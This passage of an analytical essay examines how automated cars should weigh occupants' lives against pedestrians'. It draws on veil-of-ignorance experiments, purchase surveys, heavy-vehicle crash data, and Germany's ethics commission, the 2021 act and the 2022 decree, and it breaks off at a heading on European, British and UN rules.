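Asking people to choose between saving one person and saving ten leaves no room for compromise. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, added an option that spread the risk. Their first study had 239 Italian participants with an average age of 28. In the scenario, a car carrying one passenger could not stop in time to avoid three pedestrians, and each option gave these four people different chances of surviving. The expected deaths in the last column are calculated from those chances.

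| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Minimise deaths | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1.02 |
| Help the worst off | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 1.92 |

Helping the worst off is the maximin rule that Leben proposed for cars. Here it raises the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 38%, but it leads to almost one more death than minimising deaths does. By Bruno and colleagues' figures, its expected utility is much closer to that of protecting the passenger than to that of minimising deaths, although they describe it as just below the latter.

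Every participant made the choice three times, with more information each time. First, in a version based on Rawls, they saw the chances of survival but not whose they were. Then, in a version based on Harsanyi, they saw who had which chance but did not know which person they would be. Finally, the researchers told half of them that they were the passenger and half that they were a pedestrian directly in the car's path.

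| What participants knew | Protect the passenger | Minimise deaths | Help the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chances (Rawls) | 4% | 64% | 33% |
| Everyone's chances, but not their own role (Harsanyi) | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| That they were the passenger | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| That they were a pedestrian in the car's path | 5% | 72% | 23% |

Bruno and colleagues expected people to favour helping the worst off in Rawls's version and minimising deaths in Harsanyi's, because each philosopher defended the corresponding rule. The results were the opposite. Seeing the labels "passenger" and "pedestrian" may have made people keener to share the danger. The order may also have affected the results, since everyone saw Rawls's version first.

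A second study, with 76 people and a varied order, found no significant difference between the two versions. Helping the worst off became the most popular option in both, chosen by 51% in Rawls's version and 57% in Harsanyi's. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it by sharing a link through social networks. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people behind a veil will reliably choose the neutral rule.

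Many of these choices were not selfish. A participant with an equal chance of being any of the four people has a 74.5% chance of surviving if the car minimises deaths but only 52% if it helps the worst off, so choosing the latter goes against self-interest. The researchers told participants that they had even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians, which some may have taken to mean a 50% chance of being the passenger. If so, a selfish person who saw the labels would protect the passenger, for a 66% chance of surviving instead of about 50% with either alternative, but only 6% did so.

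A car programmed to follow the majority in the second study would spread the risk, accepting more deaths so that nobody was almost certain to die. People may want this because it seems fairer, or because they dislike the idea of a machine choosing a victim. Participants may also not have noticed how many more deaths the compromise would cause, because percentages are hard to compare quickly.

### After people learn their place

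In Bruno and colleagues' first study, thinking impartially about the dilemma did not stop people from protecting themselves once they learned their role. Participants had just considered the dilemma twice without knowing their role when they made a final choice. Only 28% of those who learned that they were the passenger wanted the car to minimise deaths, compared with 72% of those who learned that they were a pedestrian in its path.

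However, fewer than three in ten of the passengers chose the option that almost guaranteed their own survival. The largest group chose to help the worst off, which gave them a 42% chance of survival instead of 1%. Many people apparently wanted some protection without sacrificing others completely.

In the second study, all the participants who learned their role were pedestrians. Of these, 64% supported minimising deaths when it would save them, but about a quarter did when it would kill them. Their answers therefore changed because of the danger to themselves, not because of sympathy with pedestrians or passengers as a group.

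Choices made behind the veil of ignorance can last longer outside traffic. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five experiments about an AI assistant that helped members of a group with a harvest. Participants chose whether it should help the worst-off member or maximise the group's total. Those who did not know their own position more often chose to help the worst off. They were also more likely to stand by their choice later, when they knew how it would affect them. The researchers said that results might differ in other applications and cultures, according to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*. People may be more consistent when less is at stake, since giving up part of a harvest is much easier than giving up one's life.

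Participants in a study of scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic were closer to the position of a committed driver, because they knew their own ages. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people which policy they would prefer if they did not know whether they were young or old. In samples of 414 and 1,276 people, this moved opinion towards saving younger patients and reversed older participants' opposition to that policy. People can therefore support a policy that disadvantages them when asked to reason this way, at least in a survey.

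A citizen voting on a rule for cars knows more about their own position than someone behind a veil of ignorance, but less than the passengers in Bruno and colleagues' study. Voters can't be certain which role they will have, so experiments that assign people a single role probably exaggerate how selfishly citizens would vote. The veil experiments probably exaggerate how impartially they would vote, because voters know their own habits and these experiments hide them.

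## What people say they would buy and what they do buy

Someone who would vote for neutral cars may still have a selfish reason to buy a car that favours its occupants, as Johanna and Karl did. Surveys give some idea of how many people would act on that reason, as does the market for heavy cars, which protect their occupants but put other people at greater risk.

### Six surveys from 2015

The best-known evidence comes from Bonnefon and colleagues, who surveyed 1,928 Americans online in six studies between June and November 2015 and paid each of them 25 cents. Respondents in every study considered a car that could save pedestrians by killing the people inside it. The scores in the table are out of 100.

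| Study | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each kind of car? | Median of 50 for a protective car, and 19 for a neutral one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative |
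| 4 | 267 | How many points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average support below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median of 59 without the law, 21 with it |

People in the first study also rated how engineers should program the cars, from 0 for protecting the passenger at all costs to 100 for minimising deaths. The median rating was 85. Their median prediction of what engineers would do was 70, so they expected the cars to favour passengers more than they thought right.

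Approval for sacrificing a passenger depended heavily on how many pedestrians it would save. The 23% approval for saving one pedestrian counts against a rule that favours pedestrians, but not against a neutral rule, which treats one life against one as a tie. It is also hard to reconcile with Frank and colleagues' experiment, in which about two thirds of people imagining themselves as passengers gave up their lives for one stranger. Most conflicts in ordinary traffic probably involve one or two people on each side, so the high approval for saving ten is weak evidence of what people would approve in those cases.

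The gap between approving and buying appeared in the third study. When asked to imagine a relative in the car with them, people still rated sacrificing the occupants as moral on average, but few wanted to buy a car that would do it. They weren't enthusiastic about buying a car that protected its occupants either. In the fourth study, people were willing to buy a car that would save ten pedestrians by killing one other pedestrian rather than its occupants, and they rated it highly on every other question too.

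Respondents did not want the law to close this gap. Average support for enforcement was highest when software could save ten lives, but was still only about 40. People were more willing to require software to make the sacrifice than to require human drivers to, although they thought it equally moral in both cases.

Bonnefon and colleagues call the difference between 59 and 21 huge, but warn that it reflects public feeling about a very new issue and may not last. The comparison also favours the unregulated car, because respondents knew that the regulated car might kill them but were free to imagine anything about the unregulated one.

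### Later surveys disagree about the gap

Morita and Managi (2019), in *Causes of Social Dilemma*, repeated the third study with 14,829 people in Japan. In their scenario, a car on a bridge had to either plunge into the river or kill ten pedestrians. The average likelihood of buying was 38.8 for the neutral car and 41.9 for the protective one. This gap is far smaller than the American one, but the figures are not quite comparable because the Japanese averages include people who imagined riding alone.

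About 37% of the Japanese respondents preferred the protective car, 32% preferred the neutral one, and 17% gave both a score of zero. Among those who thought it more moral to swerve and who preferred one car to the other, 61% preferred the neutral car, so roughly four in ten would have bought the car that conflicted with their own moral judgment.

Morita and Managi also found that trust widened the gap. The more people believed that automated cars would reduce accidents, the more moral they thought it was to swerve, but the more they wanted a protective car for themselves. This counts against Berkey's expectation that people will stop demanding special protection once they understand how safe the cars are. Morita and Managi suggest that people who trust the technology may take the program more literally and believe that a neutral car would kill them. Or they may think crashes will be so rare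 that buying the selfish car does little harm. But trust did not noticeably reduce interest in the neutral car, so making every car neutral might not hurt sales.

*Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles?* (Liu and Liu, 2021) found a clearer preference for protective cars in China. Its 580 respondents judged protective and utilitarian cars about equally moral but were more willing to use the protective kind and to pay extra for it. They had little intention of adopting either, which Liu and Liu conclude is a more pressing problem for the industry than the choice of crash rule.

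*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* reports a 2023 survey of 460 people in China. It offered each option separately, and 44% said they would buy a neutral car, 42% an "egoist" one and 77% one with a mixture of the two rules. But the mixed rule puts the owner first whenever the owner is in danger, and minimises deaths only when everyone at risk is outside the car. In a choice between the owner and five pedestrians, a car following the mixed rule would kill the pedestrians, just as an egoist car would. The mixed rule may have been more popular than the egoist one because it sounded more balanced or because people saw it last. A manufacturer could conclude that customers will accept a car that favours its occupants if it is described more appealingly.

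Takaguchi and colleagues got a very different result when they put prices on the cars. After the questions already described, respondents in Britain and Japan chose between pairs of cars that cost from £15,000 to £23,000 and followed different rules. On average, a car that always saved its occupants had to be about £3,200 cheaper than a neutral one for British respondents to like it equally well, and about £6,500 cheaper for Japanese respondents. A car that always saved pedestrians had to be £10,700 cheaper in Britain, but Japanese respondents would have paid about £4,200 extra for it. Preferences varied widely within each country, and 65 of the 186 British respondents and 105 of the 346 Japanese respondents preferred the occupant-saving car to the neutral one.

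When the crash rule is only one feature among several, it may hardly matter to buyers. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, had 1,032 South Koreans choose between cars that differed in price, yearly chance of an accident, who was liable, how far the owner could personalise the software, and whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices. People wanted fewer accidents, and they wanted the manufacturer or software developer to be liable for them. An average effect near zero could also mean that opposite preferences cancelled out. Men, people in cities and people on lower incomes were more likely to favour protecting the driver. If city-dwellers are more often on foot when they come into conflict with a car, their preference is the opposite of what self-interest predicts.

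The American gap between what people call moral and what they would buy can reappear. When Martin and colleagues had participants consider only the passenger's position, they preferred to buy the protective car, although they rated the neutral one as more moral. With a family member in the car, they rated the protective car as more moral too. By contrast, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked participants to program their own cars. Most chose to save five pedestrians over the driver, though their answers depended on how likely each side was to be hurt.

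Together, these surveys support a weaker claim than the one Bonnefon and colleagues made in 2016. Many people would prefer a car that protects them, particularly if they are thinking about their families. But the evidence no longer suggests that few would accept a neutral car if both kinds were on sale.

### "Full stop"

In *Ethics of self-driving cars*, published on Leiter Reports, the philosopher Brian Leiter takes the objection to its extreme. He writes that nobody will buy a car that would sacrifice its driver to save others, "Full stop", and that people won't use such cars even if the law requires them. He concludes that manufacturers will have to imitate the self-preservation instincts of human drivers, perhaps within limits. In *All things equal*, a study of experts on automated cars, one participant similarly argued that the software should be egoistic because human drivers are.

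If Leiter is right, there won't be any neutral cars on the road, so it makes no difference whether citizens would be safer with them. Even if a law stopped companies from selling protective cars, people could keep driving themselves.

One of Leiter's readers questions how selfish drivers are, since people instinctively put themselves at great risk to avoid hitting pedestrians, deer and even squirrels. A car that imitated them would sometimes endanger its occupants, and for worse reasons than a neutral car would. The same reader thinks buyers would accept software that protected them from human drivers' mistakes but protected innocent pedestrians even at some risk to the passengers.

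Even taken at face value, the surveys do not support Leiter's claim about everybody. In the 2015 studies, a median of 19 out of 100 indicated reluctance rather than universal refusal, and 44% of the Chinese respondents said they would buy a neutral car. But a new technology can fail even if some people buy it, so it matters how many would not.

Surveys are a poor guide to what people will buy. In 2015, hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, so respondents had to imagine both the car and how they might die in it. Takaguchi and colleagues warn that people may not do what they say. Even within surveys, willingness to buy can differ from willingness to pay, as Yoo, Kumagai and colleagues found in *Willingness to Buy and/or Pay Disparity*, with more than 180,000 people in Japan. The same weakness affects the encouraging results, in which people say they would pay thousands of pounds extra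 for a neutral car, because those answers are also hypothetical.

Saying that a car "will sacrifice" its driver also makes a remote risk sound planned. In the lane-position example, a thousand passes a year under the neutral rule raised an occupant's yearly risk of death by four in a million. At €5 million per life, the value used in the insurance example, avoiding that extra risk is worth €20 a year. Buyers regularly accept much larger risks to save money, such as by choosing a small car or keeping an old one. A modest discount might therefore overcome their reluctance, unless they especially dread being killed by their own car. Krügel and Uhl found that Germans would accept small extra risks to themselves for others' sake, which suggests that this dread is weaker when death is unlikely.

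Another of Leiter's readers compares neutral cars to vaccination. People accept a tiny risk from a vaccine because they are safer if enough others have it too, and many would vote to make it compulsory. Bonnefon and colleagues make the same comparison but point out that some parents resist compulsory vaccination. The parallel is also imperfect because a vaccine usually protects the person who has it, whereas a neutral setting on your own car protects only other people. The comparison therefore works better as an argument for a law than as a prediction about what people would buy.

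### The market for heavy cars

Buyers already choose between their own safety and other people's when they decide how heavy a car to get, as in Berkey's example of the large sport utility vehicle. The standard estimate of the harm to others comes from Anderson and Auffhammer's *Pounds That Kill* (2014), which used data on 4.8 million collisions in eight American states. It found that being hit by a vehicle that is 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) heavier raises the risk of death by 40% to 50%, if the weight of one's own vehicle stays the same. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities* gives the probability of a death in a collision as 0.19%, or about 19 deaths in 10,000 collisions. Another 1,000 pounds on the striking vehicle would raise this to 27 or 28. The risk of serious injury rises by 17% to 20%, according to ACCESS Magazine's *Pounds Kill*. Anderson and Auffhammer put the total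 harm to others at $136 billion a year.

A newer study suggests that this problem extends beyond the United States. *Consequences of Vehicle Accidents* (Auffhammer, 2026) describes an analysis of Swedish crashes that compares vehicles of the same model but different weights, which helps to separate the effect of weight from that of design. Another 1,000 pounds on the striking vehicle raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by about 50%. The more severe crashes also led to lasting losses of earnings and employment for victims.

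Pedestrians suffer as well, partly because heavier vehicles tend to be taller. Streetsblog's *Op-Ed* (2021) reports the economist Justin Tyndall's study of American metropolitan areas. The pedestrian death rate rose by 3.6% for every 10% of vehicles that changed from cars to light trucks, which include pickups and sport utility vehicles. Tyndall found some evidence that larger vehicles protected their own occupants, but no significant effect on motorist deaths overall.

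In June 2026, a New York Times investigation estimated that the move to taller and heavier vehicles causes 200 to 400 extra pedestrian deaths a year in the United States. ETSC's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026) summarises the investigation and a projection for Europe by the campaign groups T&E and Clean Cities. The groups project that if cars in Europe keep growing at the present rate, about 2,600 more pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users will die between 2026 and 2040 than if sizes return to those of the early 2010s.

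People who buy vehicles that endanger others seem to do so partly for their own protection. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) reviews studies showing that buyers treat size as a safety feature. In one of them, news of fatal crashes nearby affected what people bought. The economist Michelle White called the result an arms race, in which each buyer seeks protection from everyone else's heavy car.

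Duong and Scott say there is very limited evidence that this spiral exists. They used Texas sales and crash records to estimate what would happen if safety ratings took weight into account, which American ratings do not. If the average vehicle became 100 pounds heavier, buyers would respond by choosing vehicles about 7 pounds heavier. By itself, a response that small would soon fade, since those 7 pounds would prompt a further increase of only half a pound. Still, they estimate that the new ratings would immediately increase the costs from deaths by as much as $215 million.

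### How far weight resembles a crash rule

A heavy car, like an occupant-favouring rule, protects the buyer while strangers, who have no say, bear the risk. Each buyer gains whatever others do, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Protection is one of the selling points of heavy cars, which suggests that people are willing to protect themselves in this way.

The weight *k*, which measures how much a rule favours occupants, gives a rough idea of how selfish such purchases are. If buyers know the risks and care only about safety, someone who accepts *B* extra deaths outside the car to prevent *A* deaths inside must have a *k* of at least *B*/*A*. ACCESS Magazine reports that the private safety benefit of a heavier vehicle is about as large as the harm to others, so *k* need only be about 1. SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024) quotes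 an estimate by The Economist that the heaviest 1% of sport utility vehicles and trucks take more than a dozen lives in other vehicles for each life they save, which implies a *k* of at least 12.

But real buyers do not know these figures, and they care about more than safety. A heavy vehicle has more room, can tow a trailer and gives a higher view of the road. Many buyers also misjudge how well a heavy vehicle protects them. Streetsblog's *Study* (2025) reports an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that weight above about 4,000 pounds adds little safety for occupants. The average American car already weighs 4,100 pounds. Someone who buys a 6,000-pound vehicle therefore either wants it for other reasons or is mistaken about how much safer it is, and in neither case have they knowingly traded a dozen strangers' lives for their own.

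If manufacturers had to disclose a car's crash rule, its danger to others would be harder to overlook than that of a heavy vehicle. Pickup advertisements don't mention the greater risk of killing people in other cars, whereas the description "always saves its occupants" makes that danger almost explicit. Some people who happily drive a heavy vehicle might be ashamed to choose that setting. Others might choose it more readily than a heavy car, because it would add nothing to the purchase price or the cost of fuel and parking.

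Buying a heavy car also differs from choosing a crash rule that puts occupants ahead of pedestrians. Extra weight protects the driver mainly in collisions with other vehicles and adds hardly any protection in a collision with a pedestrian, so the pedestrian deaths that heavy vehicles cause are mostly a side effect. The crash rule would deliberately shift danger from occupants to pedestrians. The market for heavy cars shows that many people will overlook harm to strangers, but it isn't good evidence that they would deliberately choose it.

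Buyers can also see and feel a car's weight, while its position in a lane differs by centimetres. If regulators said nothing about crash rules, most buyers would probably never ask about them. They might start asking if safety ratings scored automated cars only on how well they protected the people inside. A manufacturer could then improve its rating by moving risk onto cyclists. An agency could prevent this by also counting injuries outside the car. Duong and Scott favour leaving weight out of the ratings for the same reason.

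### Could a neutral rule cost lives by delaying adoption?

Bonnefon and colleagues' most serious warning is that a law requiring neutral cars could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying people's switch to automated cars. One of Leiter's readers bluntly concludes that the cars should prioritise their occupants, because replacing human drivers matters far more than programming a car to choose whom to spare.

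Suppose that automated cars would save 500 lives a year once everybody used them, and that a neutral rule would save 5 more. If the rule delays the whole process of adoption by a year, it costs 500 lives in total. It then needs 100 years to repay them at 5 a year. If the rule saves 50 a year, it takes ten. In general, the number of years is

(years of delay) × (lives that full adoption saves each year) / (extra lives that the rule saves each year).

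Some people might never switch, which would be worse than a delay because the loss would recur every year. The last column shows the largest share of users a neutral rule could permanently deter and still save at least as many lives as if everyone used cars that prioritise their occupants.

| Extra lives saved by the neutral rule each year | Years to repay a one-year delay | Permanent loss of users that cancels the benefit |
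|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 25 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.1% |

The safer automated cars are, the harder it is for the rule to save 50 lives. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that automation could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. If it saved 500 lives a year by preventing 90% of deaths, about 56 people would still die each year. To save 50 of them, the rule would have to prevent almost every remaining death, including those that involve no conflict. Saving 5 is much more plausible. If automation saved the same 500 lives by preventing only half of all deaths, another 500 people would still die each year, and the rule could save 50 by preventing a tenth of those deaths.

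The arithmetic supports the critics if a neutral rule would delay adoption by a year, but it is much less certain that it would. The 2015 surveys compared a car that might sacrifice its owner with one that respondents knew little about. In Britain, Takaguchi and colleagues asked about each rule in turn. People were as willing to buy under a law requiring neutral cars as under one requiring cars to save their occupants, averaging 4.1 on a seven-point scale in both cases, so neutrality itself was probably not what put people off.

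Price may be a bigger obstacle to adoption than whom the cars protect. In *Autonomous vehicles: Willingness to pay and the social dilemma* (2020), Morita and Managi found that Japanese consumers would not pay enough for automated driving to give it a meaningful share of the car market. If price is what holds people back, adoption will not depend much on whether the cars are neutral or favour their occupants.

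Prioritising occupants could also delay adoption. Pedestrians who learned that a company's cars would sacrifice them to save a passenger might campaign to keep those cars out of their town. A year's delay would lead to the same 500 deaths whether reluctant buyers or angry pedestrians caused it.

Takaguchi and colleagues suggest letting owners choose a rule at first and making one compulsory after automated cars have largely replaced the others. By then, people could no longer avoid the rule by driving themselves. If the rule would save 5 lives a year, postponing it for ten years would lose at most 50 lives, a tenth of the number lost by delaying the adoption of automated cars by one year. If it would save 50 a year, the two losses would be equal. These figures overstate the loss from postponing the rule, because few cars would be automated in the early years. However, owners who had paid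 for a protective car might later object to a software update that removed the protection.

A government could also settle for a rule that moderately favours occupants. In *Autonomous Vehicles: Moral dilemmas and adoption incentives*, Feess and Muehlheusser (2024) model a regulator who has to allow fairly high protection for occupants to get enough people to adopt the cars. In the model, a larger safety advantage can raise or lower the best level of protection. A likely reason is that safer cars attract more buyers by themselves, which reduces the need to favour occupants, but more lives are lost for each person who still doesn't buy one, which makes adoption more important.

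In an extension of the model, pedestrians and cyclists also take more care when cars give occupants more protection. That may save lives, but by making walking and cycling more frightening, which someone who walks a lot would have reason to consider a drawback.

### When people hire the car

Leiter's objection is about buying cars, and many people may never buy an automated one. One of his readers expects people to subscribe to fleets and summon a car when they need it. The fleet companies would then routinely install broadly neutral software, and most passengers would not know or care.

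Robotaxi riders get into cars without knowing how the software would weigh their lives against a cyclist's, which shows that people will ride without a promise of protection. They might still refuse if they knew the rule was neutral. If customers tolerate a rule only because nobody has told them about it, they have hardly chosen it out of self-interest.

Even informed riders would have little at stake on any one trip. If a ride involves three close passes, and the neutral rule adds four in a billion to the rider's risk of death on each, the extra risk is worth about six cents at €5 million per life. A slightly lower fare or a shorter wait would easily make up for it. A parent who sends a child to school alone in a robotaxi might still look for a company that promised to put its passengers first, since thinking about family strongly affects people's answers in surveys.

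The company also has a financial reason to protect people outside the car, as Cruise's settlement showed. If it has to pay as much compensation for a dead pedestrian as for a dead passenger, it will pay the least under the rule that minimises deaths.

People who hire an autonomous car can still be blamed for the harm it causes. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of responsibility for crashes by fully automated vehicles, found that people in China and South Korea held the occupants of robotaxis more responsible for harm than passengers in ordinary taxis. They expected the occupants to foresee what might happen, although they did not think the occupants had more control over the driving. Passengers who share that view may prefer a company that is careful with pedestrians, or may decide not to use robotaxis at all.

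A law requiring neutral robotaxis would probably delay adoption less than the same law for private cars. Someone who feels uneasy in a robotaxi can go back to driving the next day, but a buyer who is put off by neutral private cars may keep an ordinary car for another ten years. Leiter's objection therefore remains strongest in suburbs and rural areas, where robotaxis are likely to be scarce and people will keep buying their own cars. Many people there also have high occupant shares, so they have little selfish reason to want neutral cars.

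## What governments and voters have decided

A law can set the crash rule instead of leaving it to buyers, and Germany and the European Union have partly done this. They forbid automated cars to prioritise occupants over people outside when lives are at stake. But they have not settled whether a car should save the larger group, so manufacturers still decide much of what a neutral rule would cover.

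### Mercedes-Benz changes its answer

The German rules partly go back to a 2016 remark by Christoph von Hugo, Daimler's head of active safety, that automated Mercedes cars would put their owners first. According to the car website Autohub, he told the magazine Car and Driver that the outcome is uncertain when a car sacrifices its occupants, and that the uncontrolled swerve may still kill the people it spared at first.

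That is a reason to estimate risks carefully, not to favour occupants. Suppose a car with one occupant is heading for two pedestrians. If it stays on course, the occupant is safe but each pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 1.8. If it swerves, the occupant has a 90% chance of dying and each pedestrian still has a 20% chance, so the expected number is 1.3. The neutral rule allows for von Hugo's uncertainty and still favours swerving. It would favour staying on course only if each pedestrian had more than a 45% chance of dying after the swerve.

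When asked about the interview, Daimler complained that it had been misrepresented and said it had made no decision in favour of occupants. It said that neither programmers nor software may weigh human lives against each other, and that the law in Germany and other countries forbids doing so. It said it would build whatever the law allowed and the public accepted.

Neither statement revealed how the company's software weighed risks, so the correction is evidence only of what Daimler felt able to say in public. Even so, Daimler evidently found it hard to defend an open policy of favouring occupants, although some customers would have liked one. In 2022, the German government issued a decree with a clause known as the "Mercedes rule", which Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes as a response to the original remark.

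### The German ethics commission

When von Hugo spoke, the German ethics commission had just started work on the same question. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of an automobile club and a consumer federation. No member came from an association of cyclists or pedestrians. The commission published twenty rules, which Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* describes as non-binding recommendations.

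Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents and has four parts:

- Software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- Manufacturers may be justified in programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

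The ban on personal features overrides Moral Machine players' strong preference for sparing the young. It can also be hard to apply, because age affects how likely someone is to survive a collision. Suppose a car must endanger either an 80-year-old, who would have a 30% chance of dying, or a 30-year-old, who would have a 10% chance. The neutral rule, which minimises expected deaths, would endanger the 30-year-old. The software would give both lives equal weight but would still use age to estimate the risks, and the wording of the ban does not make clear whether that is allowed.

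It seems contradictory to ban offsetting victims against one another but allow software to reduce their number. The commission defended the reduction by arguing that it is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be at risk, and compared it to compulsory vaccination. But it refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree on whether to make an exception when several people are already in immediate danger, such as two groups who are both in the car's path.

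The sentence about uninvolved parties matters most for the choice between occupants and people outside the car. Riders help create the danger, so a car may not save them by steering into someone on a café terrace. It is less clear who else counts as uninvolved. A pedestrian on a crossing takes part in traffic but adds almost no danger to it, while a cyclist adds a little.

The commission's report gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead and can either head towards them or drive over the cliff. The commission held that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, and that protecting oneself does not automatically matter less than protecting innocent people. But if the children are uninvolved, the car may not sacrifice them either. In that case, staying on the road would break one principle and leaving it would break the other. Braking in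 a straight line, as Davnall recommends, would avoid steering at anyone, but most of the remaining risk would fall on the children.

Rule 5 is more relevant to ordinary driving. It asks manufacturers to design cars that drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". Taken literally, this would require the car in the lane-position example to stay as far from the cyclist as possible, well beyond the neutral position, which would put its occupants at some additional risk. But the phrase comes in a passage about preventing critical situations, so the commission probably meant only that cars should drive considerately.

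### What the German act left out

The German parliament made some of these recommendations binding in a 2021 act. The act requires an automated car to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above everything else, and it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Kirchmair points out that the act contains neither a general ban on offsetting lives nor a duty to save the greater number. The act also omits the commission's sentence about uninvolved parties.

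The 2022 decree filled part of this gap. When a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's, the protection of other road users and uninvolved people "must not be subordinated to the protection of the occupants".

The decree rules out any weight *k* above 1. It allows the neutral rule and, as worded, a rule that favours people outside the car. It is unclear what the decree requires when the numbers of people at risk inside and outside the car differ. If two occupants and one pedestrian are in danger, a neutral car saves the occupants. Its manufacturer could argue that the car subordinated nobody, because each life counted equally. The pedestrian's family could reply that the car saved its occupants at the pedestrian's expense.

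Kirchmair finds it understandable that legislators avoided the question of whether the number of lives at stake should count, given the commission's disagreement, German history and the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. Most German legal scholars interpret that guarantee as a strict ban on offsetting lives against one another. They rely on a 2006 judgment in which the constitutional court refused to let the state shoot down hijacked airliners, because this would use innocent passengers merely as a means to save others.

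The guarantee of human dignity may also protect occupants. Kirchmair quotes two legal scholars, Stender-Vorwachs and Steege, who argue that a law ranking an occupant's life below those of pedestrians or cyclists would violate it. If they are right, German legislators could not require manufacturers to favour pedestrians, although the decree would let a manufacturer choose to do so.

Kirchmair thinks the airliner is a misleading comparison. Shooting it down means deliberately killing particular people who are almost certain to die, whereas a car's software compares risks to people nobody could have identified when engineers wrote it. Road users also face similar risks, so they might all agree beforehand that cars should protect the larger group. This is the self-interest argument in legal form, and it has the same weakness, since many people can predict that they will usually be in the car.

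Kirchmair argues more persuasively that having no rule also needs a justification. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable measures to protect life. If the law requires cars to save the greater number, the state shares responsibility for the deaths of the smaller group. If it forbids this, more people die than necessary. If it does neither, manufacturers decide. Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 arguably neither forbids nor requires software that minimises deaths, but that legislators have to choose.

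The closest precedent Kirchmair finds is the Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces used a gas that affected both hostages and terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights held that using this potentially lethal force did not violate the right to life, and the decisive reason was that the hostages had a real chance of surviving. The ruling might help to defend software that puts someone at risk to save others. But the rescuers were trying to save the same hostages they endangered, while a passer-by gains nothing when a car swerves towards them.

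Few cars have operated under the German rules. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, says in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that Germany's move from trials to regular operation has stalled, while other countries are advancing much faster.

### The programmer and the railway official

German criminal law may forbid software that favours occupants even without a special rule for automated cars. Wörner argues this in *Der Weichensteller 4.0*, using a case that the jurist Hans Welzel described in 1951. A runaway goods wagon is heading for a passenger train. A railway official switches the points and sends the wagon onto a siding, where it kills three workers.

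The official has killed three people and needs a defence. Self-defence fails because nobody has attacked anyone. Necessity can justify harming someone only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the one sacrificed. On the prevailing German view, no number of lives can outweigh other lives, so switching the points was unlawful. The official may still escape punishment, because German courts and scholars excuse some people who break the law in a hopeless emergency. Leaving the points alone would have been lawful, although many passengers would have died.

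Wörner treats the programmer like the official. A programmer who makes a car save its occupants at the expense of uninvolved people has no justification, for the same reason. The programmer has no excuse either, because somebody writing software is not facing an emergency.

Wörner also rejects two proposed solutions to the dilemma. Some lawyers might say that the programmer has a duty to each group not to kill it, and may choose between these duties because it is impossible to fulfil both. Others treat such deaths as part of the risk that society permits when it allows traffic. Wörner accepts that some risk remains permitted, but not that this resolves the dilemma.

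If the reasoning is sound, it applies beyond cars that favour their occupants. Welzel's official acted unlawfully despite probably saving far more people than died, so steering a neutral car at one passer-by to save five pedestrians would presumably be unlawful too. The argument therefore supports leaving uninvolved people alone, which is closer to Lawlor's position than to minimising deaths.

It also fits ordinary driving poorly. A programmer who moves a car 20 cm towards the truck has not decided to kill anybody, and expects fewer people to die. The ethics commission's comparison with airbags seems more suitable. An airbag that inflates improperly can kill someone, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to minimise such risks.

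Kirchmair warns against taking any rules for software from such cases. Criminal lawyers invented these cases to decide whether to punish one person afterwards, whereas a legislature decides beforehand how millions of cars should behave. Eric Hilgendorf, the criminal lawyer who led the commission's work on unavoidable harm, takes a middle position, arguing that saving many people cannot justify killing one, but that we still have a duty to keep deaths as low as possible. His view would condemn the killing but still tell the programmer to choose the path with fewer deaths, which is awkward for a programmer who wants to obey the law.

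### European, British and UN rules

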